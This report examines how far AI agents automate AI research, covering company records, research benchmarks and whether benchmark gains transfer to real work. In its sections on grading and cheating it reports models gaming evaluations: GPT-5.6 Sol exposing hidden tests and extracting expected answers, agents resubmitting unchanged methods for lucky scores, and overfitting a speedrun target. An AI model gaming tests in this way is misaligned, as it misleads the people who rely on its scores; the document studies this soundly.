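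A closed loop needs high reliability because research strings many tasks together. An agent with an 86 per cent chance of success on each short task would complete ten in a row only 22 per cent of the time. If an automatic check caught every failure and the agent got a second attempt, the chance would rise to 82 per cent. Both figures assume that failures are independent, which is optimistic for second attempts at the same task. Loop closure may therefore advance fastest where checking takes little effort, even without a better model.

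Part of the rise may come from the choice of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks suit an agent, agents would succeed more often even if the model had not improved. If they grew more confident and delegated harder tasks, the figures would understate the model's improvement.

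Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports success rates of 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

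### How much the agents run

OpenAI's figures on the volume of agent work have risen much faster than its success rates. According to its July 2026 report, the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Because that share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. A rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would have transformed how the company uses its research compute, while a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would have left nearly all of that use unchanged. Telling these cases apart requires the starting level.

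Usage data make steep growth believable. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median active user in its research department got 56 times as much output from the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

Machines were therefore already doing three quarters of OpenAI's research work, measured in hours. Hours are a poor measure of loop closure, because an agent that spends all night on a failed attempt adds as many as one that succeeds. Even in October, agents failed or needed help on 65 per cent of tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

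### Who sets the agenda

The records show the least automation in steps 1, 2 and 7. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced up to August. That is weak evidence on its own, because an important decision can take only a sentence, but OpenAI's interviews on where ideas come from support the same conclusion.

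Pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models, Infobae reports.

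These are recollections by people with some stake in the answer, and it is hard to tell who did what in joint work. But the change between two models released about ten weeks apart would matter for loop closure if it continues. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

The same report shows that coding agents can be very useful without closing the research loop. The median researcher would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months, although researchers still make most of the choices themselves.

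There is also some evidence that people at OpenAI can curtail a line of research. On 7 August the company confined Astra to more secure research environments, after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips, so total activity barely fell.

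Both companies' records are consistent with the October finding by Sarma and colleagues that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Nothing at Anthropic had reached AL5, and OpenAI defines its intern as working under human direction. The finding covers only what laboratories disclose, and Sarma and colleagues note that no laboratory reports systematically on how much of its research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's interviews are early attempts to measure the first and last of these, but each company uses its own method.

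### What an outside checker would need to see

In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. METR, an outside reviewer, had access to non-public documents when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. Anthropic has since said that it will embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

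Such an evaluator should draw the sample of work herself from complete logs that include failed and abandoned tasks. For each task, she would need the original instruction, the agent's transcript, every human intervention and the final result. She could then re-rate Anthropic's levels or OpenAI's successes by hand and see how often the automatic rater was wrong.

She would also need to know when each project entered and left each step. She could then see whether work waits for people, for chips or not at all, which a percentage of automated tasks can't show. She could use the permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose to see which decisions agents may take alone, and the logs to see how often they do. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report certain metrics confidentially, or publish them only as industry-wide totals.

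The hardest record to obtain is probably one showing who proposed each of the latest model's main improvements, who decided to adopt it, and how much it contributed. Cunningham and colleagues include the share of technical advances produced by AI among the data they want from companies. A simple count would not be enough. If AI proposed 10 of 20 improvements but those 10 brought only 5 per cent of the total efficiency gain, people would still be supplying nearly all the progress.

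## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

OpenAI's and Anthropic's records cover whatever work researchers chose to delegate, so they reflect those choices as well as the agents' ability. A research benchmark fixes the task. It gives the agent a goal, such as making a program run faster, and a budget of time, money or compute, then scores the result automatically.

Automatic scoring makes a test objective, repeatable and cheap. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that it only works where a few numbers chosen in advance can capture success. Such numbers don't capture how well an agent chooses a hypothesis, or whether it recognises that an approach has failed and starts again. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that AI systems have improved themselves most where a formal check can verify the result and least where a model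 judges its own work. So even when a benchmark has no flaws and the agent doesn't exploit it, a high score is mainly evidence of how well the agent does research that is easy to check.

### Speeding up a small training run

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. The code must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would make it 4 times as fast after four to eight hours of work.

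A run that originally took 52 minutes would take about 17 minutes after Opus 4's changes, 13 after the researcher's and one after Mythos Preview's. If each further fourfold speed-up took the researcher as long as her first, she would match Mythos Preview after 11 to 23 hours. She would probably need longer, because people tend to make the obvious changes first.

Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up in real training, because the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparing models on the same code is safer, and by that measure they improved greatly in one year.

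### Choosing the next step

Deciding what to try next is much harder to score. Anthropic used real sessions from January to March 2026 between its researchers and Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

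Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance could move either figure by 8 or 9 points.

The choice of cases strongly favours the models. It picks out decisions that led to detours, and some of those were sensible decisions that turned out badly. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Assuming all research decisions are of these two kinds, a model with these win rates would beat the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were detours. That seems implausible for experienced researchers, so the 64 per cent doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than they do.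 The rise from 51 per cent is better evidence of progress, because it compares models on the same kind of case.

### What agents and people achieve per dollar

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that accounts for cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

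METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR asked two prolific contributors how long their improvements had taken, and estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 per run, including the cost of chips, trying to beat a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026.

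| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up after repeated measurement | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Under the middle assumption, Opus 4.8's horizon corresponds to 22 hours of a researcher's time. With the full $10,000, people would have gained about 4 per cent, well over twice as much as either agent. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but this apparent progress disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

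As the table shows, the horizon depends heavily on the cost of human progress. METR's figure of $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, and a higher figure would make the agents look better. However, the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tuning too closely to the exact target, for instance by stopping training the first time the model reached it.

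A gain of 1.5 per cent on this run, about 1.3 seconds, is far smaller than the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test. The two tests used different models, but most of the gap probably comes from the starting code, because dozens of people had already spent two years improving the speedrun.

### Why agents gain quickly and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People pick slowly but can reach the whole tree. An agent picks fast and cheaply, but only up to a certain height. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

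λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that the agent can find, x_H and x_A are spending on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. The first term covers improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, 40 of them within the agent's reach. Every $1,000 of agent work finds half of those still within its reach, and every $1,000 of human work finds a tenth of all that remain. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

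| Spending | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 30 | 19 |
| $3,000 | 35 | 27 |
| $4,000 | 38 | 34 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 65 |

The agent finds improvements twice as fast at first, but people catch up once spending reaches about $4,600, which is the agent's expenditure horizon in this example. Spending another $4,600 on the agent would yield fewer than two more improvements, while spending it on people would yield 24. Adding a second agent can therefore help much less than adding a second researcher, even when one agent is worth as much as one researcher.

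The cheapest plan uses both the agent and people. The laboratory spends about $1,900 on the agent, then switches to people once they would find more improvements per additional dollar. With $4,600 in total, this plan finds 47 improvements, compared with 38 if the laboratory uses only the agent or only people.

In this model, a new AI system with a longer reach causes a jump in progress, which then slows again, whereas in most growth models a better system speeds up research permanently. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth because new systems arrive so often. As in the other models, progress without people has a threshold, which is met when the improvements found by one generation bring a larger number of improvements within reach of the next.

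The model leaves out some things that would help agents, such as people's discoveries creating new easy improvements and agents helping people with their own work. In METR's speedrun tests, the newer models didn't hit a hard limit. Their gains kept growing as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending added about the same amount as the last, much as Naam expects for large numbers of agents.

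Cunningham and Shetty's very loose reading of the evidence from March 2026 is that an agent can contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem before it needs a stronger model or better software around it.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation to test agents on research that a program can't grade. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a model for tables have changed in character. An agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which the original authors graded as they would a conference submission. Because the original papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look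 up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, chips for experiments and internet access. They repaired broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with almost no human help on the engineering. Both papers were far below the standard, and the authors gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

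The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but their judgement after that was poor. They tested the ideas on small datasets, often artificial or chosen by hand, gave up on them too early and narrowed their claims. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Kirgis and colleagues also had the agents consult AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human graders later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

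A second attempt at the data question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had similar problems. The agent did find a suitable real-world dataset, but it used up the $3,000 in just over two days and made no novel contribution.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. No human researcher attempted the same task in six days. A human might well have failed to write an acceptable paper too, but probably would not have stopped with half the budget left, as the AI system did.

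A newer benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), uses follow-up questions to 15 scientific papers. The papers' original authors confirmed that they knew of no published work on these questions, so agents may search the internet freely. The agents run on newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In early experiments they often stopped without a complete submission, as did the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, so the benchmark lets them continue for up to five rounds. Stopping early is easier to fix than poor judgement, since a simple program can prompt an agent to continue.

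How much these failures matter for self-improvement depends on how laboratories make progress. Anthropic argues that field-changing ideas come years apart, and that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents could speed up that work a lot without being able to write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

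### Repairing ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents choose their own methods but scored the results automatically. Alignment failures are unwanted behaviours such as deceiving users or agreeing with their false beliefs. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to retrain a small open model to reduce the failure. The models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip.

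An agent's score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that its method closed. A method that closed half the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth would have an ordinary average of 37.5 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't succeed by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring another. The rules disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and forbade copying answers from a stronger model.

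For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents worked with only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise, which supports using several.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the researchers had to submit their ideas untested, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The best of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest between people and AI.

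Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This seems to conflict with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues saw, probably because a poor first idea does little harm when an agent gets a reliable score within the hour and can try again many times. In the shadow evaluations, experiments took longer and the agent had no score for judging which direction was worth pursuing.

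Cheating had little effect on the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. They warn that their findings may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and they did not check whether the repairs persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

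### From a small experiment to the next model

The recursive-improvement thesis requires an agent's discovery to work in a much larger model, be used to train the agent's successor, and make that successor better at research. Very few tests cover even the first two steps.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that the agents' best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the difference in size between such small models and those that laboratories sell is many times greater. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

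A method that people discover on a tiny model can also work on much larger ones. Muon, a training method that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun in October 2024, cut the run's time by 21 per cent. Developers now also use it to train large models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. The maintainer of the speedrun thought that the agents' changes in METR's test would be less useful elsewhere because they mostly adjusted existing settings. Small tests can also miss methods that help only at large scale.

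If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, Opus 4.8's 1.5 per cent gain on the speedrun is worth about six days of progress. An agent in a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a larger gain in March 2026. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tried about 700 changes to his code for training a small model and found about 20 that together gave an 11 per cent gain, worth about six weeks of progress. That would be a lot for two days of agent work if the gain held for the largest models and agents could repeat it. The apple-picking model gives a reason to doubt that agents could repeat it without a stronger AI model.

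A laboratory can avoid the problem of scale by having agents improve the code of its large models directly. Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent. This improved the training of a production model, but only to a limited extent. If that piece took up a tenth of the training time, the whole run would be about 2 per cent faster.

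Chen, Wen and Kirchner came closest to testing whether an AI can improve its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 (ECI score 156) repair ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (ECI score 158). The agent could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, the best of which used about 2,400 training examples. After training on these, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

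A model can therefore do a useful part of the work on a slightly stronger one. However, the 65 per cent figure comes from the audit the agent was optimising for, and the ten failures are only part of what alignment training has to cover. The repairs could free researchers for other work, but they concerned Opus 4.8's behaviour rather than its research ability, so they don't show that Sonnet 5 can make its successor a better researcher. OpenAI has claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train another model, but Kirgis and colleagues note that this model was smaller.

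In a more direct test, a laboratory would first list the improvements that agents had found, before anyone knew which of them worked at scale. It would then train models of several sizes with and without these improvements, using the same compute, to see whether the gain shrinks as the models grow. Finally, it would give each pair of models the same unfamiliar research problems and the same budget. If the models with the agents' improvements found more new improvements than the others, the laboratory would have measured one full turn of the loop.

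## Telling transfer across tasks from benchmark gains

The research problems in that experiment have to be unfamiliar, because a model can improve on familiar ones without becoming more useful. Transfer is improvement that carries over from the tasks on which a developer trained or tested a model to other tasks. The most similar tasks are new items from the same test. For example, a model that has got better at one published set of bugs should also do better on new bugs of the same kind. Different tests are less similar, and real work is the least similar because somebody has to be willing to use the result.

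How far a gain must transfer depends on whether the claim is about the self-improvement loop inside a laboratory or about the wider economy. A model that got better at published coding problems but not at fixing the laboratory's own code would contribute to neither.

### How a score can rise without transfer

A model may have seen a benchmark's solutions during training. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code to fix it. The problem counts as solved if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see. Since the projects are public, the original fixes can end up in training data.

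OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for such cases. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the project's release notes.

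Those 31 problems make up 6.2 per cent of the test. The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Memory could produce a rise of that size, but it doesn't necessarily explain this one, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

A developer can also train a model on tasks in the same format as the test without using any of the test's items. Developers rarely publish their training tasks, so the evidence for this is indirect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with other models. On three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. On a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line best fitted the progress of both kinds of model.

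WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI detected no speed-up in progress on this benchmark, and suggests the reason may be that developers haven't focused their recent training on this set-up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

Faulty grading can raise or lower scores. After its first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that an AI-assisted review had found 27.4 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a panel of software engineers had found 34.1 per cent to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

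Some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little of what the task asks for. The AI-assisted review found this flaw in 4.1 per cent of all tasks, and the engineers found it in 9.4 per cent. Most of the other flaws should make a correct solution fail, for example because the tests require details that the task never mentions. Both reviews found such flaws in roughly a quarter of the tasks, so a model that solved all the others would score about 75 per cent. The best score is higher, so either the model inferred some of the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it had memorised them, or the reviewers were too strict.

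Models also exploit weak grading. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

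| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate of the model's time horizon puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is 24 times as long, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons doubled every four months. The usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the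 long-run trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

Finally, a score can rise because the same model runs in a better harness, the software that passes it the task and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. Its official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and, once the history became too long, dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the old history instead raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

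The gap is also large for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on non-public games. The "standard" harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" also preserves its private reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
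| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Both are useful, but switching between them when measuring progress is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the standard harness. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 when both models use the standard harness.

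A better harness can help a laboratory do research, so its effect is real. But the gain should be credited to the model and harness together, and a laboratory whose agents already have a good memory gets no new help when a benchmark's harness adds one.

### Two models with the same public gain

Suppose two developers each release a new model, and both models score 60 per cent on a public coding test. Their predecessors both scored 40. The developers then give all the models three kinds of work that none of them has seen. (The numbers are invented.)

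| | Both older models | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding test | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| New items of the same kind | 40% | 58% | 43% |
| A different coding test | 30% | 44% | 31% |
| Real jobs whose results a client accepts | 20% | 30% | 21% |

Model A's improvement carries over to every kind of work, while model B's hardly extends even to new items of the same kind. Model B's public score therefore mostly reflects something other than skill at such problems. Memorisation alone could explain it, since model B would score 60 per cent if it had memorised 30 per cent of the public items and solved 43 per cent of the rest.

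A point on one test needn't represent the same improvement as a point on another, so a 10-point rise in acceptance doesn't show that half of model A's 20-point gain failed to transfer to real jobs. The informative comparison is between the two models on the same work.

The real jobs are also the hardest to measure. With 100 jobs for each model, the 9-point difference between A and B has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 jobs each, the standard error falls to about 3 points. Testing both models on the same jobs would also help, but somebody would still have to judge the results.

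If a capability index included only the public test, the two models would look equally improved. A laboratory using model B would see the index rise with almost no increase in research, which would weaken the link from capability to research effort in the feedback loop.

### Fresh items and different targets

Private items rule out most memorisation, but a gap between public and private scores can have causes other than memorisation. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, compared with its official score of 7.8 per cent. The model may have benefited from seeing the public games in training, or those games may be easier. A test maker can separate these explanations by writing one pool of items and choosing at random which ones to publish.

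Items written after a model's training ended can also rule out memorisation, even if they are public. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. That is only one success, and the model could have learned about similar games. New items also don't protect against training on the test's format, since they normally keep the old format. To address that, the test maker has to change the conditions, for instance by limiting attempts or removing tools.

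Comparing developers can help because they don't all aim at the same tasks. If training on code improved only code, a company that concentrated on it would pull ahead only there. Ho and colleagues found some specialisation of this kind. Claude is relatively strong in code and weak with images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. They call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

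In the same analysis, a single capability number per model explained on average 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The companies' models that are strong in one field therefore tend to be strong in others, and specialisation is a fairly small departure from this pattern.

### Whether one factor explains the gains

This pattern resembles the general factor in human intelligence testing, where people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that "general intelligence" in this sense means a correlation between abilities, not a large number of them. He treats models as test-takers and looks for such a factor in the results of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, released between 2019 and 2025.

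Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank in one field therefore predicts its rank in another field almost as well as it predicts its rank on a similar test. Epoch AI's related analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, finds one large factor and a much smaller one that roughly corresponds to being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. The second factor is only borderline significant.

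*ADELE technical blog* lists three studies, which found one, two and three factors respectively. It attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent all cognitive tasks. Kinds of work that no benchmark tests can't show up as separate factors.

Even a single strong factor wouldn't prove transfer. Suppose every developer has one team for code, one for mathematics and one for images, and each team improves only its own field. Newer models will then be better at all three, and the scores will correlate strongly even though no gain carried over between fields. The essay *General capability* makes the related objection that the factor measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which people choose and design partly in response to what current models can do.

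A laboratory could test for transfer from a particular kind of training, such as coding practice, by using two copies of a model. It would give one copy extra practice on code and the other the same amount of ordinary training, then compare them on tasks other than coding. Differences between the copies would show how far the coding practice carried over.

### Whether people would use the code

In a March study, METR (2026) asked whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use in real software projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems from three projects. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change.

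Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had adopted. They accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so if maintainers would accept a model's changes for 34 per cent of the problems, its adjusted score is 50 per cent.

On average, the models scored 24 points lower by this standard than on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even after the adjustment. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

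Whether the gap grows matters more for measuring transfer than how large it is. If it stayed at 24 points, acceptance would still rise one point for each point gained on the tests. METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that were the best at their release, the estimated difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test scores. So the study shows clearly that the tests overstate how much code is usable, but gives only weak evidence that they overstate the rate of improvement.

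Many more changes passed the tests with Claude Opus 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the number that maintainers accepted barely rose, because changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed on code quality instead. This is still some progress, since a person can probably tidy up working code more easily than repair broken code.

METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good work, but their findings can both be right. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the 500 problems in the full test. METR had maintainers review a small sample of changes that failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, and a model can fail a flawed test with a solution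 that is also wrong. Maintainers also expect more than working code, so they may reject a solution that works.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas people usually revise their changes after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The models are now old, and repeating the study with current ones that can respond to reviews would show whether the gap has closed. To study the loop inside a laboratory, the best version of this experiment would use the laboratory's own research code, which is closer to the tasks in OpenAI's company records.

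### Narrow and broad capabilities

For the wider economy, it matters whether gains *keep* carrying over from narrow capabilities to broad ones as algorithms improve. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate is the same as before, except that the path back to discovery runs through narrow capability alone. The direct effect and this path must still add up to more than one. For broad capability to accelerate too, the sum has to exceed one after the addition of a further term:

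% change in the response of broad capability to algorithmic efficiency, per 1% rise in efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues call this term a superelasticity because it measures how an elasticity itself changes. If it is zero, every one per cent gain in efficiency raises broad capability by the same percentage, and the two accelerate together. If it is negative, each further one per cent gain in efficiency raises broad capability by a smaller percentage than the last.

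Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the path through narrow capability contributes 0.8. The sum is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. With a superelasticity of −0.3, the sum for broad capability is only 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then makes efficiency grow 15 per cent faster, but reduces its effect on broad capability by 19 per cent. Broad capability therefore grows 7 per cent more slowly after each doubling, even while research on algorithms keeps speeding up.

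Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the term is close to zero for overall capability. They infer this from the nearly straight-line rise of capability on the ECI with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, assuming that better algorithms work like more compute. But the ECI is built from benchmarks, so this trend doesn't show that performance on hard-to-check work has kept up. METR limited its finding about Anthropic's pace to well-specified tasks, so that finding doesn't show this either.

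A more direct estimate would have experts judge each generation of models on a fixed set of work, with new items each time. If a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raised the share of acceptable results from 20 to 30 per cent in one generation but only from 30 to 34 per cent in the next, the gains would be transferring less to broad work. Researchers would have to hold training compute constant or subtract its effect.

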